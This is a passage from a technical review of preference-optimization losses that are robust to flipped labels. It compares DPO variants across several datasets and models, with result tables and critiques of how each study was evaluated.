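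Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, repeated the IMDb test with flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and ten random seeds. They kept GPT-2-large, the classifier, the filter and the number of pairs, but trained for three passes. Their own method, Hölder-DPO, minimizes the average over pairs of

Hölder-DPO: −(1 + γ) σ(m)^γ + γ σ(m)^(1+γ)

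where γ is a constant that they set to 2. The slope of this loss then has size 6 σ(m)² σ(−m)², which is the same for a label the policy agrees with and one it contradicts by the same margin. It is largest at m = 0 and approaches zero on either side, so a strongly contradicted label eventually has no influence. Statisticians call a loss with this property redescending.

Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every flip rate, reaching 0.942 at ε = 0.4. rDPO was one of the methods it beat, so it must have scored below 0.942, compared with 0.99 in the original test. Both tests used the same model, classifier and flip rate, which suggests that rDPO's near-perfect score depended on training settings as well as on the loss.

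Because the flip rate was known, Fujisawa and colleagues could also check how well their method estimates it. The estimate was accurate up to ε = 0.2 but reached only 0.24 when the true rate was 0.4. With γ = 6 the estimate rose to 0.41 and the average reward rose to 0.956, compared with a reward of 0.898 with γ = 1. That difference in reward is about half the original gap between DPO and rDPO. An experimenter who knew the flip rate could have chosen γ = 6, but Fujisawa and colleagues point out that the rate is usually unknown in practice.

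### How the losses grow with the flip rate

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how plain DPO declines as noise increases, on harder tasks than movie sentiment. They did not compare robust losses. The policy was T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, and the gold models were T5-XXL, with 11 billion. They trained one gold model on the human preferences in Reddit TL;DR and another on those in the helpfulness part of HH.

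For each prompt, the SFT model generated eight answers, which Gao and colleagues grouped at random into four pairs. The gold model labeled every pair, and the researchers then flipped labels at rates from 5 to 50 percent. They trained with β = 0.5 and repeated each run with 5 to 10 seeds. They measured the trained models' win rate against the SFT model, with the gold model as judge.

The researchers kept pairs of responses with close gold scores. When they tried discarding pairs whose gold scores implied a preference probability below 0.8, they lost more than half of the data. Before the random flips, the response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred, however small the difference.

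The win rate fell slowly at first and then steeply as the flip rate rose. Below a flip rate of 30 percent, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, 10 points of noise could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 percent, where the policy won more than half of its comparisons with the SFT model on both tasks. The curves had much the same shape for two kinds of content-dependent noise.

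One would expect this shape if flips mainly remove information. At a flip rate of ε, the share of information left is (1 − 2ε)². Going from 10 to 20 percent flips therefore removes less than half of the remaining information, but going from 30 to 40 percent removes three quarters. At 45 percent, only 1 percent of the original information remains. TL;DR has 93,000 training entries, so with four pairs for each, that 1 percent would still be equivalent to about 3,700 clean labels, which can be enough to improve on the SFT model.

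The result at a 50 percent flip rate needs a different explanation. The labels are then random, and with unlimited data DPO would leave every margin at zero and the policy unchanged, giving a win rate of 50 percent. Gao and colleagues found a win rate below 50 percent, so training on pure noise made the model worse. The most likely cause is that the policy memorized individual labels and moved away from the reference policy in arbitrary directions. Correcting for shrunken margins would not fix this.

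Models newer than T5 and GPT-2 show a similar early decline. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels. Plain DPO won 45.9 percent of comparisons at a flip rate of 10 percent, 41.7 percent at 20 percent and 34.5 percent at 30 percent. Each 10-point increase in the flip rate lowered the win rate by 4 to 7 points, which is within Gao and colleagues' range, although the baseline is different. The test only partly follows the gold-reward design, because the reward model graded the answers but the training labels came from GPT-4's scores.

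### What a gold reward model can't show

Outside simulators, gold reward models are also trained on noisy labels. Gao and colleagues' gold models were trained on human comparisons, so the experiments could treat the annotators' mistakes as correct. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) was trained on UltraFeedback and other data labeled by GPT-4, so a high gold reward means agreement with an approximation of GPT-4's preferences.

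*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows what such errors might look like. The experimenters trained reward models on HH after swapping up to 50 percent of the labels. With DeBERTa, accuracy stayed above 61 percent up to a swap rate of 30 percent. But as more labels were swapped, the correlation between score and answer length rose, from 0.16 with the published labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. A gold model with such a bias would label longer answers as better and then reward the policy for writing them, which would count as success in a gold-reward test.

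In Coste and colleagues' overoptimization experiments, a policy could exploit errors of this kind to keep gaining on a learned reward model while its gold reward fell. They could see this only because they had a second, larger model to check against. When the gold model both labels and grades, the experiment has no such check. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, which gives it less opportunity than PPO to find and exploit errors, but it can still learn any bias in the labels.

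Grading with several reward models is a partial safeguard. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of methods for cleaning preference data, repeats its main measurements with two other reward models. Their scores are on different scales, but the same method comes first in most cases. But all three reward models are based on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 or 3.1 models, so they may share some errors.

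Human judges provide a stronger check. Dubois and colleagues ranked 11 systems in simulation and again with human feedback, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. The systems ranged from an untuned base model to GPT-4, so this is good evidence that simulated preferences can separate methods that differ a lot. It is weaker evidence for robust losses, which often differ by a few points.

The size of a gain transferred less well than the ranking. According to the simulated judges, PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels won 46.8 percent of comparisons with an OpenAI model, 10 points more than the SFT model it started from. When people judged, the PPO model trained in the simulation won 43 percent and the SFT model won 44 percent.

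## What do flip tests on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data show?

HH's labels come from people rather than a gold reward model, so experimenters who flip them have to evaluate the trained policies with held-out labels or a language model judge.

In the original test of rDPO on HH, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained on the published labels without injecting flips and tried to correct for the labels' natural noise, whose rate they didn't know. They ran rDPO on GPT-2-large with assumed flip rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, measured preference accuracy on part of the test set, and kept the best value, 0.1. They then trained models with DPO and cDPO on the same data and repeated the comparison with Llama-2-7B. A judge model compared each policy's replies with the chosen replies in the dataset, with Llama-2-13B-chat judging the GPT-2-large policies and GPT-4 judging the Llama-2-7B policies.

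With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved on the SFT policy's win rate by 51.2 percent, DPO by 45.8 percent and cDPO by 39.2 percent. With GPT-2-large, the improvements were 24.3, 22.2 and 18.3 percent, in the same order. If these are relative changes and the SFT policy won 40 percent of its comparisons, DPO would have won 58.3 percent and rDPO 60.5 percent.

Wu and colleagues cite the success of ε = 0.1 as a sign that HH contains natural noise. It probably does, but the best-performing ε does not measure the noise rate. The extra term in rDPO also enlarges margins, which can help by itself if β is too high. The smallest value tested was 0.1, so a smaller one might have done better.

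### Pythia-2.8B with up to 40 percent flips

Wu and colleagues did flip HH labels, at rates from 0.1 to 0.4. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on HH for one pass to obtain the reference policy, then trained each method for one more pass with β = 0.1. GPT-4 compared the policies' replies with the chosen replies in the dataset, but only for the models trained with no flips and with 40 percent flips. The results, in percent, were:

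| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% flips | Accuracy, 30% flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 61.5 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Measured by accuracy, Dr. DPO is better than DPO but hardly more robust to flipped labels. Flipping 40 percent of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy by 8.4 points and Dr. DPO's by 7.4. Dr. DPO led by 3.6 points at 40 percent flips, but it already led by 2.6 with no flipped labels. Wu and colleagues attribute that initial lead to natural noise, but part of it could come from β = 0.1 suiting Dr. DPO's loss better than DPO's.

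The win rates look more favorable to the robust methods. DPO lost 5.4 points while Dr. DPO gained 5.0. However, Dr. DPO's improvement with added noise suggests that its run without flips was not using the best settings.

A second round of GPT-4 comparisons, at a temperature of 0.7, included IPO but not rDPO:

| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.3 | 48.5 |
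| cDPO | 48.0 | 46.1 |
| IPO | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 53.6 | 56.7 |

Here the flips cost DPO nothing, and Dr. DPO's lead over it at 40 percent flips was 8.2 points instead of 12.7.

Wu and colleagues also tested the HH-trained models on MT-Bench, a set of general questions. GPT-4 compared each variant's answers with DPO's. Only Dr. DPO beat DPO both without flips and with 40 percent of labels flipped. IPO did slightly better than DPO without flips but worse with them. With the larger Llama-2-13B, for which they state no flip rate, the win rates were 63.7 percent for Dr. DPO, 60.5 for rDPO, 59.1 for DPO and 53.5 for cDPO.

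Another HH experiment damaged the text instead of the labels. Masking 5 percent of the tokens left DPO with 58.8 percent accuracy, about the same as when 30 percent of the labels were flipped. Dr. DPO scored 59.2 percent, a lead of only 0.4 points, but its lead grew to 1.7 points when 15 percent of the tokens were masked.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, used the same model, dataset and flip rates to test geometric anchor preference optimization (GAPO). Its margin is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, with no reference policy. For each small batch of pairs, GAPO temporarily moves the model's parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the batch's average margin fastest. It then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fell the most, on the theory that a preference that collapses so easily is less trustworthy.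 The accuracies under random flips were:

| Flip rate | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 |

GAPO came first at every flip rate, but it never led Dr. DPO by more than 1 point. Cho, Kim and Kim probably copied the Dr. DPO results from Wu and colleagues rather than training the method again, because their figures match Wu and colleagues' rounded to one decimal. For DPO at 40 percent flips, Cho, Kim and Kim report 57.0 percent, while Wu and colleagues report 55.2. This 1.8-point difference, for the same method, model and flip rate, is larger than any of GAPO's leads over Dr. DPO.

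### Llama and Qwen models with GPT-5 as judge

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on the helpfulness part of HH and on TL;DR. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers (SFT), then ran every method for three passes, with β = 0.1 on HH and 0.5 on TL;DR. GPT-5 compared each resulting model's answers with the SFT model's on 1,000 test prompts. The column headings give the dataset and flip rate, and the entries are win rates in percent.

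| Model | Method | HH 0% | HH 20% | HH 40% | TL;DR 0% | TL;DR 20% | TL;DR 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| | cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| | IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| | rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| | Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| | UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |
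| | α-UDPO | 90.4 | 89.8 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 78.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | DPO | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |
| | cDPO | 72.8 | 70.1 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 60.5 | 51.9 |
| | IPO | 71.7 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 82.1 | 78.9 | 67.1 |
| | rDPO | 78.8 | 72.9 | 68.1 | 84.3 | 72.4 | 70.2 |
| | Dr. DPO | 80.2 | 77.7 | 68.2 | 82.9 | 80.1 | 70.5 |
| | UDPO | 83.4 | 81.2 | 73.0 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 71.3 |
| | α-UDPO | 81.3 | 80.3 | 73.2 | 86.3 | 84.9 | 71.5 |

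With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 85 percent has a standard error of about 1.1 points. With Llama on HH at 40 percent flips, UDPO won 85.6 percent of comparisons and rDPO won 84.4 percent, a gap small enough to be chance. UDPO's lead of almost 16 points over DPO is too large to be chance. With Qwen, UDPO led both rDPO and Dr. DPO by nearly 5 points, which is harder to attribute to sampling error.

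On TL;DR, much of DPO's deficit does not come from injected flips. The Llama model trained with DPO was 15 points behind α-UDPO with no flips and 22 points behind at a 40 percent flip rate. Even IPO, which is not a noise correction, beat DPO by 14 points on the published labels. Either the natural noise in TL;DR or the training settings hurt DPO badly.

Tuning also favored the robust methods. At each flip rate, Wang and colleagues tried three values of the noise setting for cDPO, rDPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO, while plain DPO has no such setting and β stayed fixed. But the extra attempts can't fully explain the results, since cDPO also had them and still averaged below DPO over the six columns for both models.

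The candidate flip rates for cDPO and rDPO were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which include both true values. The candidates for UDPO were a = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to assumed flip rates of 0.29, 0.38 and 0.44. UDPO therefore always overestimated the injected flip rate in the 0 and 20 percent tests. It still did well, as the proof that overestimating is harmless would predict. The unscaled UDPO loss was more sensitive to a than α-UDPO, for which Wang and colleagues recommend 0.8 as a default.

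To check GPT-5's verdicts, three people judged the first 100 test prompts for Qwen on HH with 40 percent of labels flipped. Their judgments gave DPO a win rate of 62.6 percent, UDPO 67.6 and α-UDPO 69.0. GPT-5's figures on the same prompts were 62.0, 71.0 and 68.0. The human judges also preferred responses from the models trained with the corrected losses, but a lead of 5 points on 100 prompts is weak evidence.

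### Golden HH, an easier version

*Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, by Kong, Xu and colleagues, describes a 2024 flip test on Golden HH, a variant of HH that Tianchi Cai and colleagues introduced. Kong and colleagues kept only its single-turn conversations, which cut the training set from 42,537 pairs to 12,066 and the test set from 2,312 to 654. The chosen and rejected replies are far easier to tell apart than in ordinary HH. After training with 10 percent of labels flipped, several methods agree with more than 97 percent of the held-out labels, while no method in the Pythia tests exceeded 67 percent even without flips. Since a model can predict the held-out labels this well, few of them can be random errors.

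The proposed method, PerpCorrect, fixes flipped labels in the dataset before training. It uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's tokens are, on average, under a model.

1. The experimenter trains a helper model with DPO on about 50 clean pairs.
2. For each noisy pair, the experimenter subtracts the log-perplexity of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. A high difference suggests a flipped label.
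3. A fitting procedure approximates the distribution of these differences with two bell curves, one for clean pairs and one for flipped pairs.
4. The most clear-cut pairs join the helper's training data, with the suspected flips reversed, and the process repeats over several rounds.
5. The experimenter reverses every label beyond the point where the two curves cross and trains the final policy on the result.

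The algorithm as printed has the comparison in the last step backwards, so code that followed it literally would reverse the clean pairs.

Kong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with β = 0.1, after supervised fine-tuning on general instructions rather than on HH replies. The table gives accuracy on the held-out pairs. Its last row is for the reward model they trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for use in PPO.

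| Method | 10% flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.5 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 53.2 |
| SLiC | 96.7 | 87.8 | 76.2 | 58.6 |
| IPO | 98.1 | 92.7 | 79.2 | 61.6 |
| cDPO | 96.0 | 90.9 | 83.2 | 65.6 |
| rDPO | 96.7 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 90.5 |
| PerpCorrect, then DPO | 97.5 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| Reward model | 96.6 | 92.7 | 90.2 | 86.3 |

With 40 percent of the labels flipped, DPO's accuracy was close to chance, but the reward model still got 86 percent right. The noisy labels therefore contained enough information to learn the preference, and DPO didn't learn it. Most likely, DPO memorized wrong labels. That would also explain why cDPO, which caps the margin of a memorized pair, was up to 15 points better than DPO here.

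Reward models aren't always so robust to label noise. Wang and colleagues trained some on HH data with flipped labels and used them to pick the best of 20 answers from the SFT model. Raising the flip rate from zero to 40 percent lowered the win rate by 10 points with Llama and by almost 20 with Qwen. DPO's win rate with Qwen fell by 17 points.

PerpCorrect has the advantage of training on clean pairs, and its accuracy depends on how many it gets. At 40 percent flips, its accuracy was 81.4 percent with 10 clean pairs, well below rDPO's. Accuracy rose to 94.2 percent with 30 pairs and 96.0 percent with 200. PerpCorrect also doubled the total running time, from about 12 hours to 24.

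The methods ranked in the same order with phi-2, a smaller model, when 40 percent of labels were flipped. DPO scored 55.0 percent, cDPO 66.7, rDPO 84.6 and PerpCorrect 96.4. The rDPO result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points.

rDPO's success on Golden HH did not carry over to OASST1, a collection of conversations that people wrote and rated in 35 languages. On OASST1, phi-2 did worse with rDPO than with DPO at every flip rate. At 40 percent, it scored 45.2 with rDPO, 52.4 with DPO and 68.5 with PerpCorrect. Kong and colleagues' Golden HH results therefore depend partly on how clear the preferences in that dataset are.

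### Which results agree?

The damage that flips do to plain DPO varies enormously from one setup to another:

| Study | Model | Measure | DPO before | DPO at 40% flips | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | Accuracy | 63.6 | 55.2 | −8.4 |
| Cho, Kim and Kim | Pythia-2.8B | Accuracy | 63.3 | 57.0 | −6.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | Win rate against chosen replies | 54.4 | 49.0 | −5.4 |
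| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Win rate against SFT | 85.4 | 69.8 | −15.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-3-1.7B | Win rate against SFT | 75.4 | 58.2 | −17.2 |
| Kong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Accuracy, Golden HH | 92.5 | 53.2 | −39.4 |
| Kong and colleagues | phi-2 | Accuracy, Golden HH | 93.2 | 55.0 | −38.2 |

"Before" means no injected flips, except on Golden HH, where the lowest flip rate was 10 percent.

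Part of the variation comes from the different scales. An accuracy of 63.6 percent on imperfect test labels is only 13.6 points above guessing, so it can't fall by 39 points. Measured as a share of the lead over 50 percent, the loss was 62 percent for Wu and colleagues' Pythia model and 44 percent for their Llama-3.2 model, although the Llama model fell by more points. On Golden HH, DPO lost about 90 percent of its lead. Wang and colleagues also trained differently, making three passes over the data at ten times Wu and colleagues' learning rate, which gives a model more opportunity to memorize wrong labels.

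Some rankings repeat despite these differences. At 40 percent flips, rDPO beat DPO by 2 to 37 points in every HH test that included both. IPO also beat DPO at that rate with Llama-3.2, Qwen and both tests' older models, except in the MT-Bench comparison. In the IMDb test, IPO had finished behind DPO. On ordinary HH, cDPO was never more than 2 points above DPO and was often below it, so its large gains on Golden HH are an exception.

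It is less clear whether rDPO or Dr. DPO performs better. Wu and colleagues found that Dr. DPO performed better at every flip rate, with a win rate 8 points higher at 40 percent. In Wang and colleagues' HH test with Llama, rDPO led at 20 percent flips and by 2.8 points at 40 percent. With Qwen, Dr. DPO led by almost 5 points at 20 percent, and the two were level at 40 percent.

Each team's method has the best overall score in its own paper, so a method's results are more persuasive when another team uses it as a baseline. Wang and colleagues, who had no stake in Dr. DPO, found that it beat DPO by 10 to 12 points on HH with 40 percent of labels flipped, close to the 12.7 points that Wu and colleagues had reported. Both comparisons are with DPO at β = 0.1. Wu and colleagues also varied β on HH and report that Dr. DPO had the higher preference accuracy at every value they tried.

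## What do flip tests on UltraFeedback show?

Researchers have tested several of the newest robust methods on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's scores. Two teams also retrained rival methods under their own settings, and their results help show which of a method's reported advantages also appear outside the paper that introduced it.

### ROPO with up to 40 percent flips

Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback Binarized after flipping 0, 20 or 40 percent of the labels. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, a standard set of instructions, with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The win rates, in percent, were:

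| Model | Method | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | −7.9 |
| | IPO | 88.5 | 87.3 | 82.9 | −5.6 |
| | rDPO | 87.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | −3.7 |
| | cDPO | 76.3 | 63.6 | 58.9 | −17.4 |
| | ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 | −3.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | DPO | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 | −6.5 |
| | IPO | 59.8 | 55.4 | 50.1 | −9.7 |
| | rDPO | 57.8 | 57.0 | 55.9 | −1.9 |
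| | cDPO | 54.0 | 55.4 | 54.2 | +0.1 |
| | ROPO | 68.9 | 69.4 | 66.7 | −2.2 |

ROPO has the highest win rate in every column, and its win rate falls less than half as much as DPO's. But DPO's 90.6 percent is the published score of Zephyr-7B-β, which another team trained, so DPO's drop with Mistral reflects both the flips and differences between two training runs. Between 20 and 40 percent flips, where Liang and colleagues trained both models, DPO lost 3.5 points and ROPO lost 0.9.

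With Llama-2-7B, ROPO led by 8.4 points with the published labels and by 12.7 with 40 percent of labels flipped, so most of the lead at 40 percent was already present without added flips. In the 2025 ICML version of the paper, Liang and colleagues say that ROPO's advantage increases with the noise rate. That is true of these Mistral results, but with Llama the lead was slightly larger at 20 percent flips than at 40.

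ROPO's leads were larger on Reddit TL;DR. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, ROPO's summaries beat the dataset's chosen summaries 75.8 percent of the time with Mistral and 79.2 percent with Llama, while DPO's did so 49.6 and 35.2 percent of the time. Without injected flips, ROPO was already ahead by 16 points with Mistral and 22 with Llama.

ROPO changes the training data as well as the loss, so Liang and colleagues also tested its parts separately, using Mistral on UltraFeedback. At 40 percent flips, the loss alone scored 86.3 percent, 3.7 points above DPO. Filtering out high-loss pairs raised the score to 88.1, but adding new pairs built from the policy's own answers lowered it to 87.7. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but in these figures the loss adds about twice as much as filtering at both 20 and 40 percent flips. The new pairs helped most when no flips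 were injected, adding 1.6 points.

### RE-PO and GAPO: less evidence from flips

RE-PO's best-known results on UltraFeedback don't involve injected flips. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, start from an estimated reliability η, the share of labels they expect to be correct. For a pair with margin m, the method calculates the probability that the label is correct as

w = η σ(m) / [ η σ(m) + (1 − η) σ(−m) ]

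It then trains on the label with weight w and on the reversed label with weight 1 − w, and moves η toward the average of w. With η = 0.9, w is 0.99 at a margin of 2 and 0.55 at a margin of −2. The slope of the loss has size w − σ(m), so at a margin of −2, where the policy disagrees with the label, the pair still pulls the policy toward the label with strength 0.43, about half of DPO's 0.88. The pull weakens as the margin becomes more negative, but it never reverses as long as η is above one half.

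Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. They measured length-corrected win rates against AlpacaEval 2's reference answers. RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.5 to 35.5 percent with Mistral and from 40.8 to 44.1 percent with Llama. On the same data, rDPO scored below DPO with both models, at 28.1 percent with Mistral and 37.3 percent with Llama.

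The 7-point gain with Mistral depends heavily on two settings, the initial η and how fast η changes. Cao and colleagues tried seven alternatives, changing one setting at a time, which scored between 30.1 and 33.4 percent. All seven still beat DPO, but by only about 3 points on average. The 35.5 percent in the main results comes from the combination that scored best on the same benchmark.

Cao and colleagues injected noise into copies of UltraFeedback only to check the estimate of annotator reliability, η. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and treated GPT-4o's labels as correct. The estimate closely followed the true value as they added noise, including when one simulated annotator was less reliable than another. This shows that RE-PO can estimate how many labels are wrong, but not that it can identify which ones or that the resulting policy writes better answers.

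Cho, Kim and Kim ran one test of GAPO on UltraFeedback with flipped labels, training Mistral-7B-Instruct with 20 percent of them flipped. GAPO scored 27.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, compared with 27.4 for Dr. DPO and 25.1 for SimPO, the earlier loss from which GAPO takes its margin.

Without flips, GAPO scored 35.7 and SimPO 32.1. The flips lowered GAPO's score by 7.9 points and SimPO's by 7.0, which narrowed GAPO's lead from 3.6 points to 2.7. GAPO was therefore better than SimPO in this test but not more robust to flips. Its 0.4-point lead over Dr. DPO is also smaller than the standard deviation of GAPO's score across three training seeds, which was 0.7 points without flips.

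Dr. DPO is one of several methods that use distributionally robust optimization. *DPO-PRO* (2025) applies a less compute-intensive form of it to uncertainty about the preferences themselves, aiming to avoid the excessive caution of earlier versions.

### PLC-DPO with one fixed recipe

Cho and colleagues, who developed PLC-DPO, ran the broadest comparison. They trained every method for one pass over the data with β = 0.01, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones frozen. They kept PLC-DPO's settings the same throughout and used Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, to judge the answers.

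Their main summary covers 57 cells, where a cell is one combination of training dataset, base model and set of test prompts. The base models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In each cell, the opponent was DPO trained on the same data, so a score of 50 means no improvement. The comparison includes γ-PO, the method from *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, which gives each pair its own target margin. The mean win rates were:

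| Training data | Cells | PLC-DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | γ-PO | RE-PO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 48.0 | 59.6 |
| Golden HH | 15 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 52.7 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 39.0 |
| Nectar-60k | 14 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 48.7 | 49.9 | 34.6 |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 7 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 48.9 |
| All | 57 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 49.2 | 46.7 |

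None of these 57 cells contains injected flips, so PLC-DPO's mean of 60.5 measures performance on the labels as published. PLC-DPO leads DPO overall but is level with it on Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, which Cho and colleagues consider comparatively clean.

rDPO's second place comes entirely from Golden HH, where it also did well in Kong and colleagues' flip test. Without that dataset, its mean falls to 47.1, below DPO, while PLC-DPO's falls to 55.6.

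ROPO shows the opposite pattern. It nearly matches PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback, which Liang and colleagues used to develop it, but loses badly to DPO on Golden HH and Nectar-60k. In its worst cell it won only 12.7 percent of comparisons, while PLC-DPO's lowest score was 41.2 percent. ROPO discards a fixed 20 percent of the pairs, which wastes correct labels when most labels are correct, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large losses. Its settings probably needed adjusting for the new datasets, which the fixed-recipe design didn't allow.

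Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback Binarized with 5 to 30 percent of the labels flipped. They compared the resulting models head to head with a model trained by DPO on clean labels, using prompts from Vicuna, a set of general questions.

| Method | No flips | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
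| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| RE-PO | 61.3 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 53.1 | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| γ-PO | 52.5 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| rDPO | 54.4 | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |

With 30 percent of their labels flipped, PLC-DPO and ROPO still beat DPO trained on unflipped labels, while the other four methods scored well below it. The gap between these two groups is much too wide to be chance. Differences within a group are less certain, because Vicuna has only 80 prompts and each score comes from a single run. In a separate check with no flips, PLC-DPO's Vicuna score had a standard deviation of 7 points across three seeds. Both leading methods scored highest with 20 percent of labels flipped, which is more likely to be luck than a benefit of wrong labels.

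Cho and colleagues also flipped labels in Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, using Qwen2.5-7B and three sets of test prompts. They compared each method with DPO trained on the same flipped labels, so part of any increase in win rate reflects DPO getting worse. At 30 percent flips, PLC-DPO won 72.3 and 69.5 percent of comparisons on the two datasets, and ROPO won 69.3 and 68.7. At 20 percent flips, ROPO tied with PLC-DPO on Nectar-60k and was slightly ahead on ORPO-mix-40k. Without flips, ROPO won only 25.9 percent on Nectar-60k, so whether it beats DPO there depends on how many labels are wrong.

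PLC-DPO's results depend less on exact settings than RE-PO's do. Cho and colleagues retrained PLC-DPO 24 times without flipped labels, changing one setting at a time. Every version beat DPO, with win rates from 52.9 to 64.4 percent. The default settings scored 58.3 percent, close to the average.

### RW-DPO against clean-label DPO

Luo and colleagues also tested PLC-DPO, a rival team's method, in the experiment where they measured plain DPO's decline on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used PLC-DPO's released code and default settings. They trained every method on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two passes, with β = 0.01 and three seeds at each flip rate. They then used the same Skywork reward model to compare each method's answers to 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts with those of clean-label DPO. They gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate, while for RW-DPO they chose the cut-off using one run at 20 percent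 flips and kept it fixed.

| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

This test is stronger evidence for PLC-DPO than its developers' own flip test, because another team ran it with more prompts and seeds. PLC-DPO's win rate barely changed as the flip rate rose, and at 30 percent flips it was almost 20 points above DPO's. RW-DPO did equally well. It led PLC-DPO by 1.1 points at 30 percent flips, but the standard deviation between its own seeds was 2.9 points.

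When given the flip rate, rDPO recovered about a third of what DPO lost when 30 percent of the labels were flipped. cDPO was also given the flip rate but did worse than DPO at every rate, as in Luo and colleagues' simulations.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO also beat DPO when there were no injected flips, by 3.8 and 2.8 points. Some of their advantage may therefore come from something other than correcting wrong labels, such as a better effective β.

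### Where do the corrections fall?

Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could check whether the two methods correct the right pairs. They defined a pair's correction as the weight a method places on the reversed label. If a method spread its corrections at random, the share on flipped pairs would equal the flip rate.

| Flip rate | PLC-DPO: share of correction on flipped pairs | RW-DPO: share of correction on flipped pairs | RW-DPO: flipped pairs flagged | RW-DPO: other pairs flagged |
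|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 31% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 31% | 11% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 30% | 13% |

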